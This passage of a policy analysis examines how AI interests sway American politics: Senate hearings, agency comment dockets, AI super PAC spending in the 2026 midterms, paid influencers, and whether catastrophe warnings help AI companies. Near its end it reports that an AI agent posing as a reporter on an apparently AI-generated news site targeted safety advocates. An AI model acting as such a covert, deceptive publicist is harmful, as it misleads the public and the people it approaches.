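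Two of the six hearings were about specific near-term harms. Blumenthal's subcommittee held both in 2024, one on AI and the news and the other on deepfakes. Witnesses at the news hearing included the heads of the magazine publisher Condé Nast and two news industry associations. Blumenthal's office had hosted a fellow with Open Philanthropy funding in 2023, so the hearings are some evidence against the fear that such fellows push near-term harms off the agenda. However, nobody knows which hearings the subcommittee would have held without the fellow.

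Leach's main finding is that industry witnesses presented AI as hugely beneficial, inevitable and part of America's competition with China, and that senators often repeated these themes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but added that existing systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

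Some of Leach's examples do not show a senator picking up an idea from a company. Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, telling the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and pairs this with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker used it at the first hearing, before Dally testified. Senator Chris Coons also raised the contrast with Chinese values at the first hearing, well before the executive whom Leach quotes at most length on the subject. The senators may have already held these beliefs, or picked them up from the news or from lobbyists.

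Some experts outside industry also expected large benefits from AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the pause letter, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. He and Bengio, both leading scientists alarmed about the technology, testified at the second hearing. Their testimony put the dangers on the record, but Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, responded that a pause wasn't going to happen.

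### Written comments to federal agencies

Almost anyone can send a written comment to an American agency that wants to make a rule. The agency usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also publish requests for information to gather views before a draft exists. The file for each proposal or request is called a docket.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence people supply in these comments. They searched for federal dockets on AI and kept 40, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. After removing short comments, duplicates and attachments, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, 26,540 in total. About 54% of the citations were to websites, 20% to research articles,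 19% to government documents and 6% to laws and court cases.

Longer comments contain more citations, and some groups write longer comments than others, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how many sources each group would cite in a comment of the same length. The last column below shows the model's estimate for business, about four citations, multiplied by each group's ratio.

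| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses cited sources less than every other group except individuals. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations.

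Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments *alone* let industry capture regulators with information. This conclusion is reasonable for citations, but the test is incomplete because information overload depends on volume, and holding comment length constant removes much of the difference in volume. Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company that writes long comments could still send an agency more sources than a university that writes short ones.

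Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. A company might describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an agency could find that description more useful than ten links to news articles, though it would be harder to check.

(The paper isn't consistent about its sample. It gives 40 dockets throughout the text, but a table in the appendix lists 26 for the same 2,664 comments.)

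### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret the results using two roles described by Roger Pielke, a scholar of science policy. An issue advocate promotes a particular policy and uses evidence to narrow the choice. An honest broker uses evidence to widen the options and leaves the decision to others. On AI licensing, an issue advocate might send only studies that favour licences, while an honest broker would also explain how audits, liability or leaving the law unchanged might work.

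The paper classes businesses as issue advocates because they cite little outside evidence, and civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cite every kind of source more often. But the data don't record which policies a comment supports. A campaign group could cite 50 sources of four different kinds, all to argue for a ban. The paper also suggests that civil society groups draw on "whatever sources support their position", which sounds much more like advocacy.

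Self-citation, which Tran and colleagues defined as citing a source produced by the commenter's own organisation, is another possible sign of a narrow case. Earlier public health research had found that industry did this more than others, and they expected the same for AI, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. In this part of the study, 38 organisations, about 5% of the commenters, made 55% of the self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

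Of the research that universities cited, 40% was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, yet the paper's discussion section states that businesses refer most often to their own research. Of the 117 citations businesses made to their own research, 64% were to preprints, which are papers that haven't been through peer review, compared with 38.5% of universities' citations to their own research.

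Universities employ many of the people who study AI, so they may often cite themselves because they did the relevant work. Self-citation is more worrying when an organisation is the only source for a claim that helps it, and counting self-citations doesn't show when this happens.

### The comments that the study left out

The 40 dockets originally held 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 of them, about three-quarters, for being under two pages. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the excluded comments. Nearly all the rest were form comments, with a median length of 113 words.

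The exclusion makes sense for a study of citations, because a one-paragraph comment rarely contains any. But it means the study describes organised participants much better than the public. For some near-term harms, the most important thing about the comments may be how many people wrote them.

Tran and colleagues removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns, giving as an example two letters about AI and copyright. One is from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business that serves entertainment companies. Both object that AI companies trained on their work without consent or payment. Counting such letters once is right for listing distinct arguments, but it understates the issue's salience, because each letter came from another person who cared enough to send it.

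### Why supplying evidence isn't the same as gaining influence

Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether any comment changed a policy, and many of the dockets haven't produced a binding rule that could show a change. Several studies of rulemaking on other subjects, by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If that also holds for AI, businesses could have the most influence even though their comments have the fewest citations per page among organisations.

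Even when an agency responds to a comment, the comment may not have changed the rule. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss comments they reject, because a record of considering them helps defend the rule in court.

Good evidence may still help. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But an official who values a comment may lack the power to act on it, and companies have other ways to make their case. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Even if a civil society group submitted the best-documented comment on a rule, a company could discuss that rule informally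 with the agency's head.

### Which harms each route suits

Fellowships are especially useful for drawing attention to catastrophic risk. A harm that hasn't happened has no victims to call a senator's office, so someone has to pay people to raise it. Coefficient Giving's AI budget can support such people for years, so they are already working in the office when a chance to change policy arises. Funders concerned with near-term harms could use the same method, since the law that permits these placements doesn't favour one kind of risk, but their main obstacle is the lack of an equally large budget for it.

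Hearings suit harms with a recognisable witness. A famous scientist can warn about losing control of AI, and a publisher can complain about unpaid use of its articles. Ordinary unreliability is a harder subject because a chatbot's small mistakes are spread over millions of people, so no one is an obvious witness. Harms also compete for time more directly in hearings than through any other route. This subcommittee held only six hearings in two years, so giving one to extinction would have meant adding a hearing or dropping another subject.

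Written comments suit near-term harms better than catastrophic ones, provided that an agency has asked about them. A hospital can report a faulty diagnosis and a musician can describe a lost commission, and agencies already deal with medical devices and copyright. Someone worried about catastrophe can submit forecasts and laboratory tests, but there may be no agency with the power to do what they recommend. A docket can hold thousands of comments, so they don't compete for space as witnesses at a hearing do. But officials have limited time to read them, which favours organisations that can afford to write detailed comments and follow up in person.

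## Election spending and paid publicity about AI risk

Fellows, witnesses and written comments reach lawmakers already in office, but donors can also influence who gets elected. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, two networks with money from the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars, one to keep regulation light and the other to strengthen it.

### Super PACs and nonprofits

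Both networks worked mainly through super PACs, a kind of political action committee. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, explains that a super PAC can accept unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them independently on campaigning. It reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A "social welfare" nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), doesn't have to name its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings list the nonprofit but not the source of its money.

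It can also be hard to find out what a super PAC bought. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint in which the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, alleges that two AI super PACs each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies, hiding which firms made their advertisements.

Election spending can reward helpful candidates, deter others from taking positions the spender opposes, or buy publicity that changes what voters think about. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, was a model for the AI networks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building up a huge reserve, then using it to support allies in both parties and punish candidates who wanted stricter rules.

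Much of a super PAC's power comes from lawmakers' fear of it, so it benefits from looking unbeatable. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how Fairshake kept up its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The deterrent effect of election spending is hard to measure because candidates who avoid the subject of AI rarely explain why. Deterring them may not take much spending if they know the money is available.

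### Leading the Future and its donors

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with plans for a $100 million network, as Fortune (2025) reported. It wants light regulation of AI and a single national law that overrides state laws. It funds two other super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together.

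The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, but its early filings showed $50.8 million for the same period, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure includes donations to affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to publish them. The network later claimed more than $140 million, but according to *The Influence Machine*, that total also included commitments, so donors hadn't necessarily paid all of it.

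*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Brockman, planned to give the super PAC a second $25 million but withdrew the donation, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI staff. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the super PAC then reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026.

### The money for stronger regulation

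AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races, according to an analysis Curi published in October. The sum includes donations from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. One donor, the investment manager Jacob Eliosoff, wanted to stop a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" from frightening politicians into silence. Leading the Future replied that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

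The other main network is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. When the company announced the first $20 million, it said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million.

Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from using the company's money on elections. The nonprofit still gave about $24 million to three super PACs. It could have followed Anthropic's condition by using other donors' money, but it doesn't have to identify those donors. Anthropic's gift could also have helped indirectly by covering the nonprofit's other costs and freeing money for campaigns.

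Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million by October, wants to make the AI industry's money "politically toxic". Curi calls it an AI safety group backed by technology workers. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) instead classes it as "AI populist" because its supporters are mainly concerned about who controls AI. Those supporters include teachers' unions as well as AI company employees. Some Democrats objected that the group's attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans less likely to regulate AI.

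Counting all this money as "AI safety" spending exaggerates how much of it came from people worried about catastrophic risk. People may want stricter rules because they fear extinction or because they think a few companies have too much power.

Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the side that wanted light regulation and $44.4 million from the side that wanted more. The gap may be smaller, because Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's tracker, attributes $37.6 million to the Leading the Future network alone, almost $10 million more than Gage gives for the whole light-regulation side.

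### The Bores primary

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's slightly lower total of $21.3 million is about 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

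Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result therefore did little to show other politicians that supporting AI regulation was dangerous, if that was Leading the Future's aim. *The Influence Machine* says the attack advertisements criticised Bores's earlier work at Palantir, a data analysis company, and its connection with immigration enforcement, rather than discussing AI.

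The spending may have drawn attention to AI. In an interview quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As a losing candidate, he has a reason to take that view, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also concluded that the industry's fundraising had made AI more visible to voters.

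### The November results

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the network spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose advertisements used the nickname "Data Center Darline".

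| Group | What it wanted | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and Florida's 25th District |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI industry money a liability | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Much the same as Guardrails Alliance | All six candidates it opposed lost |

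Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The three Leading the Future candidates who lost competitive races were all Republicans, as were Public First's losing candidates. In Florida's 25th District, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First.

The last two groups' record of 11 losses by targeted candidates in 11 attempts is also less impressive than it looks. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so they had only ten different targets, nine of them Republicans. The swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

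*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side that crypto and AI super PACs backed lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. The $250 million total is a poor guide to AI spending because most of the money came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were "AI boosters" on its own scorecard. To show that their views on AI hurt them, Newsweek would need to compare them with Republicans who kept similarly competitive seats.

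Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and promised to continue until 2028. But lawmakers have seen it lose, which may make them less afraid of its spending next time.

### Which harms the advertisements named

Many of the two networks' advertisements didn't mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 of their online video campaigns and found that the same network would praise one candidate for supporting Donald Trump and another for opposing him, depending on the audience. Leading the Future, for example, funded both Think Big and American Mission. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as someone who "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

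The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on one advertisement for Gober. The closest the advertisement came to mentioning AI was a reference to technology investment in Texas that would help "defeat China". ArcaMax quoted another advertisement funded by the AI industry, which praised the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle for standing up to "big pharma".

Public First often ran advertisements about subjects other than the dangers of AI. Brad Carson, one of its leaders, told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". He said people were worried about corruption and the cost of living, and that these concerns were inseparable from AI.

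An advertisement about drug companies can help elect someone who will later vote on AI, but it doesn't give viewers any reason to think about AI. This kind of spending can affect the policy agenda without changing the public agenda. It also makes election results hard to interpret, because a win after a campaign about drug prices isn't evidence that voters want any particular AI policy.

Candidates and their allies talked about technology much more openly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor in which Democratic campaigns used paid messages about "tech accountability", at an estimated cost of $60 million. It had found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech.

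The most common messages linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption. Others were about children's safety, the use of AI to deny health care coverage, and AI's dangers more generally. Tech Oversight didn't highlight copyright or chatbots' false answers as themes.

Tech Oversight campaigns for tougher rules and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to present the trend as large. Its category is also broader than AI and includes an Arizona advertisement that tied a Republican to Jeff Bezos as well as to data centre subsidies. Even so, a broad definition alone cannot explain the rise from two advertisements to campaigns in 136 races.

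Some of these advertisements made the industry's spending itself an issue. One attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, because an AI super PAC supported her. Even if Leading the Future's own advertisements avoided the subject of AI, its opponents could tell voters who was paying for them.

Data centres were the AI issue that voters could most easily act on. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question doesn't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction, so it can't show which harm mattered more.

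The prominence of data centres is hard to attribute to earlier news coverage, since Allaham and colleagues found environmental harms in only 1.9% of articles on AI's negative effects. Plans for a data centre near people's homes may have drawn more of their attention than years of expert warnings about less visible harms.

### Paid influencers and posts against safety advocates

Funders can also pay for publicity that doesn't look like advertising. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, offered social media creators money to talk about competition with China. According to Obsolete, marketing agencies proposed deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. WIRED (2026) published a sample message warning that China could obtain Americans' personal data and take their jobs if it won the AI race.

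The risk described in the video is losing to China. A viewer who accepts this warning may see safety rules as a threat, even though the video contains no argument against any particular rule. If the creator doesn't disclose the payment, the viewer has no reason to treat the opinion as a company's message.

AI safety groups also recruit creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the groups had approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Unlike the advertisements for Gober and Hoyle, these videos directly draw attention to catastrophic risk.

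Model Republic, an online publication, has investigated publicity on the industry's side. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Similar wording can suggest a shared script, but people who agree also copy each other's arguments without being paid. The offers to TikTok creators are stronger evidence of paid publicity, because several creators confirmed receiving similar offers.

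Model Republic also investigated The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named editors. One of its reporters, "Michael Chen", had asked the campaign group PauseAI to comment on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Model Republic concluded that Chen was an AI agent and that AI had generated almost the entire site. It also found that the site's ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI, according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. The site had targeted PauseAI, which campaigns against AI companies, so PauseAI had an interest in promoting these findings.

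In September 2026, Model Republic published a much larger analysis of more than 10,000 posts that attacked AI safety advocates. Model Republic acknowledged that some of the critics had no known ties to the industry, so the number of hostile posts doesn't measure how much publicity companies bought. Some people may object to the advocates' politics, doubt their predictions or resent their influence without being paid.

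A critic with no known funding ties could still have been paid secretly, especially when nonprofits such as Build American AI can keep their donors private. But the lack of a public record isn't evidence that the critic took money. Proving that would take a contract, a payment record or a credible witness, and the critic's argument could still be right.

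## Whether AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe

People who distrust warnings about AI often suspect that AI companies profit from those warnings. This suspicion gained force in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and other executives made similar calls.

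The blogger Scott Alexander, who shares the worry about AI, rejects the accusation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three versions of it. In the first, warnings advertise the product, because an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. In the second, they divert attention from near-term harms. The third, which Alexander considers the most popular, is that they lead governments to restrict AI to a few big companies. Each version predicts something different:

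| What the warnings do | Who should warn | When | Which laws they should support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise | People with AI products or shares to sell | Around launches and fundraising | None that would limit sales |
| Divert attention | Companies that near-term rules would cost most | While lawmakers are considering those rules | Voluntary standards, or rules that apply only to future systems |
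| Shut out rivals | Large, established companies | While smaller rivals are catching up | Licences and other duties that small companies can't afford |

A company would struggle to do all three at once, because shutting out rivals requires a strict new law and advertising works best with no new law.

### The tobacco comparison

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that warnings of catastrophe are a diversion. The article begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York after scientists had found evidence that smoking was harmful. The executives decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives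 achieve the same result in a new way, by talking about enormous future harms, which make the present ones look small, and by presenting themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

The evidence is mainly about timing. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. None of the executives who signed the letter then paused AI development. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that earlier official documents, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks.

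The timing fits a diversion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just come out and alarmed many people who had nothing to sell. Nonprofits organised both letters. Kayser-Bril attributes the second, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were only two of its signatories. If the aim was to stop the European Union's AI Act, it failed, because the EU adopted the act in 2024. Kayser-Bril doesn't insist there was a plot, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

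AI executives emphasise the danger of their product, unlike cigarette companies, which played it down. Kayser-Bril sees this as a new tactic that even the nuclear industry never tried. But if companies in dangerous industries nearly always minimise risk, an executive who does the opposite may believe the warning, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Calls to wait for better science

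AI companies sometimes argue much as the cigarette companies did. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies use protective technologies to influence the law. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help a company avoid existing rules, for example by moving data out of a privacy law's reach, and those that help to change future rules. Yew and Judge put safety evaluations and alignment techniques in the second group, because these can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

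Their examples include California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk. Amodei argued that the science of evaluating AI was new, and called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023 OpenAI had advised the American government to focus on developing that science. Both arguments are close to "more research is needed", an argument Kayser-Bril thought AI companies no longer made about AI.

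These examples show companies using safety research, rather than warnings of extinction, to argue for patience. The argument may have been correct, since a law that requires immature tests can make bad ones hard to replace. Companies can use concern about near-term harms in the same way. Yew and Judge cite Rodrigo Ochigame's argument that technology companies promoted "ethical AI", with its voluntary principles on bias and fairness, to avoid stricter rules after a series of scandals in 2018.

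Yew and Judge accept that a technology can protect people as promised and still help its maker escape regulation, and they don't accuse anyone of lying.

### Testing the diversion argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. They ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

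Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than warnings of catastrophe do, because it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They also doubt that companies want people to be frightened. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which seems hard to explain if fear helps its business.

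That last point is weaker than it looks, because a company could gain from an executive's general remarks about superintelligence and still lose from an engineer's account of a particular failure. A lack of evidence that warnings raised investment also doesn't show that they had no effect on it. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so an interested party contributed to the analysis.

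### The survey of 1,580 researchers

Alexander argues that the warnings are not just sales talk, because experts with nothing to sell are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group with links to the AI safety community. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and about 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

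The question has three versions, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* reproduces, and each respondent gets one of them at random:

- What is the probability that future AI advances cause such an outcome?
- What is the probability that they do so within the next 100 years?
- What is the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it?

Alexander doesn't say which version produced the figure of over half. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the one about control. The higher median is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so people should give it a lower probability. The answers are evidently rough, and they cover disempowerment as well as extinction.

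About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, or 2,778 of roughly 20,000. In 2024 AI Impacts contacted tens of thousands of people and received 1,580 responses, so the response rate was probably about 8% or less.

A low response rate matters most if worried people were more willing to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how large the effect of self-selection can be. People who chose to attend an event on AI existential risk at Harvard gave a mean probability of 50.5% beforehand, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered nearly the same question in the 2023 survey.

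Activists among the respondents can't explain the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else.

The survey shows that worry about catastrophe is common outside AI companies, which refutes the idea that the companies invented it. It gives less support to the claim that outsiders are just as worried as company staff. AI Impacts compared the two groups in 2023 but reports only that researchers in industry and in academia both had median estimates of at least 5%, so industry staff could still have been more worried. "Industry" also includes many firms besides the few whose leaders issue warnings, and some of the academics may have had company grants.

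Some researchers dislike the survey, as others dislike the warnings, because they think it draws attention away from more urgent problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven thinks vague talk of extinction serves as a "smokescreen" for those problems. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey of whether researchers are worried.

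Judging by individual estimates, executives don't seem to be the most alarmed, either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Amodei at 10–25% and Elon Musk at 10–30%, far below Roman Yampolskiy, a university computer scientist, at 99.9%. The list covers well-known people rather than a representative sample, though, and people often become well known in this debate because their estimates are extreme.

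### Early warnings and costly resignations

Some company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Alexander links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who didn't then work in technology, discussed strategy with people worried about superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he feared that companies would neglect safety as they raced each other, and he hoped to make them cooperate. The 2026 call to slow down was a more urgent version of the same idea.

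OpenAI's Sam Altman also warned about AI early. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI launched, he described a machine that doesn't care about people and "wipes us out" while pursuing some other goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the post.

This is strong evidence that Amodei and Altman didn't make up the danger to sell a product. It doesn't explain how often they mention the danger now, or why they do so at particular times. Amodei's 2026 essay came a few months before Anthropic listed its shares, which fits the claim that the warnings are advertising, but it also came within days of Coxon's resignation.

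People who resign from AI companies over safety have less to gain from warning of catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, risking about $2 million in shares. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions too. Neither had any reason to raise the price of shares they expected to lose. Alexander also describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023.

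Coxon also wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and that executives often sound calmer in the press than in private. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect the reverse. This is one person's account, but Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What companies did about actual bills

SB 1047 was a good test of the companies' motives because it dealt with catastrophic risk. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes the bill as asking the largest companies for basic documentation and review of a very narrow class of advanced models. A company that wanted to divert lawmakers from present harms should have welcomed such a bill. Large parts of the industry fought it instead, and an OpenAI executive said it might slow progress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

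The companies took different positions on the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after California's legislators amended it, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, supported the bill, while Meta opposed it.

The best evidence that AI companies want to shut out rivals comes from 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Few companies could have met the requirements, as Deborah Raji pointed out in objecting to licensing. But OpenAI later opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and the company's president became a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation.

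Anthropic has supported stricter rules more consistently, so the accusation is more plausible in its case. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, California's later law on advanced AI, but the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Other proposals would regulate a model by its development cost. Mondaq's *The AI safety executive order that wasn't* notes that this could leave out capable but cheaper models. Rules like these fall mostly on Anthropic and its largest competitors, so they would be a poor way to keep start-ups out.

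OpenAI's record better fits the accusation that companies warn about AI in general and then resist binding rules. Legum (2026) criticizes Anthropic on similar grounds in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*. Amodei wrote that AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, but Legum calls the proposed solutions "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is slowing down.

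Anthropic has carried out one of those proposals by giving METR's evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's failure to slow down isn't strong evidence of bad faith either, because a company that stops alone may only lose its place to a competitor. But a company risks little by proposing a joint slowdown that probably won't happen. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says such an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

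Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called in July for an international framework that could deliberately slow development. Unlike a voluntary standard, such a framework could limit what their own employers do.

### Companies whose leaders dismiss catastrophe

Meta is a useful comparison because some of its best-known figures played down the danger. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserve full attention. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, puts the risk of catastrophe below 0.01% and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

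Yet Meta also resists responsibility for present harms. Kayser-Bril reports that in a trial in early 2026 over whether Meta's products and YouTube were designed to be addictive, experts for the two companies argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products. Companies can therefore fight complaints about present harms without mentioning extinction.

AI companies can also profit from dismissing the risk of catastrophe, since they may avoid expensive tests and delays if they persuade lawmakers that the danger is imaginary. If both warnings and reassurance can be profitable, the fact that someone profits from a position is weak evidence of why they hold it.

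### A sincere warning can still pay

An executive can fully believe a warning and still profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that people at AI companies mean what they say, but thinks their sincerity is no reason to believe them. Someone who thinks AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful is more likely to start an AI company, and will then have both a sincere fear and a product to sell.

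AI companies may profit from a warning's claim that AI will soon be powerful, rather than from its claim that AI is dangerous. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises forecasts in which industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while a panel of experts typically expected slower progress. Such a gap would be likely if the leaders were advertising their products, but AI has advanced quickly since then, so the gap isn't good evidence that they were exaggerating.

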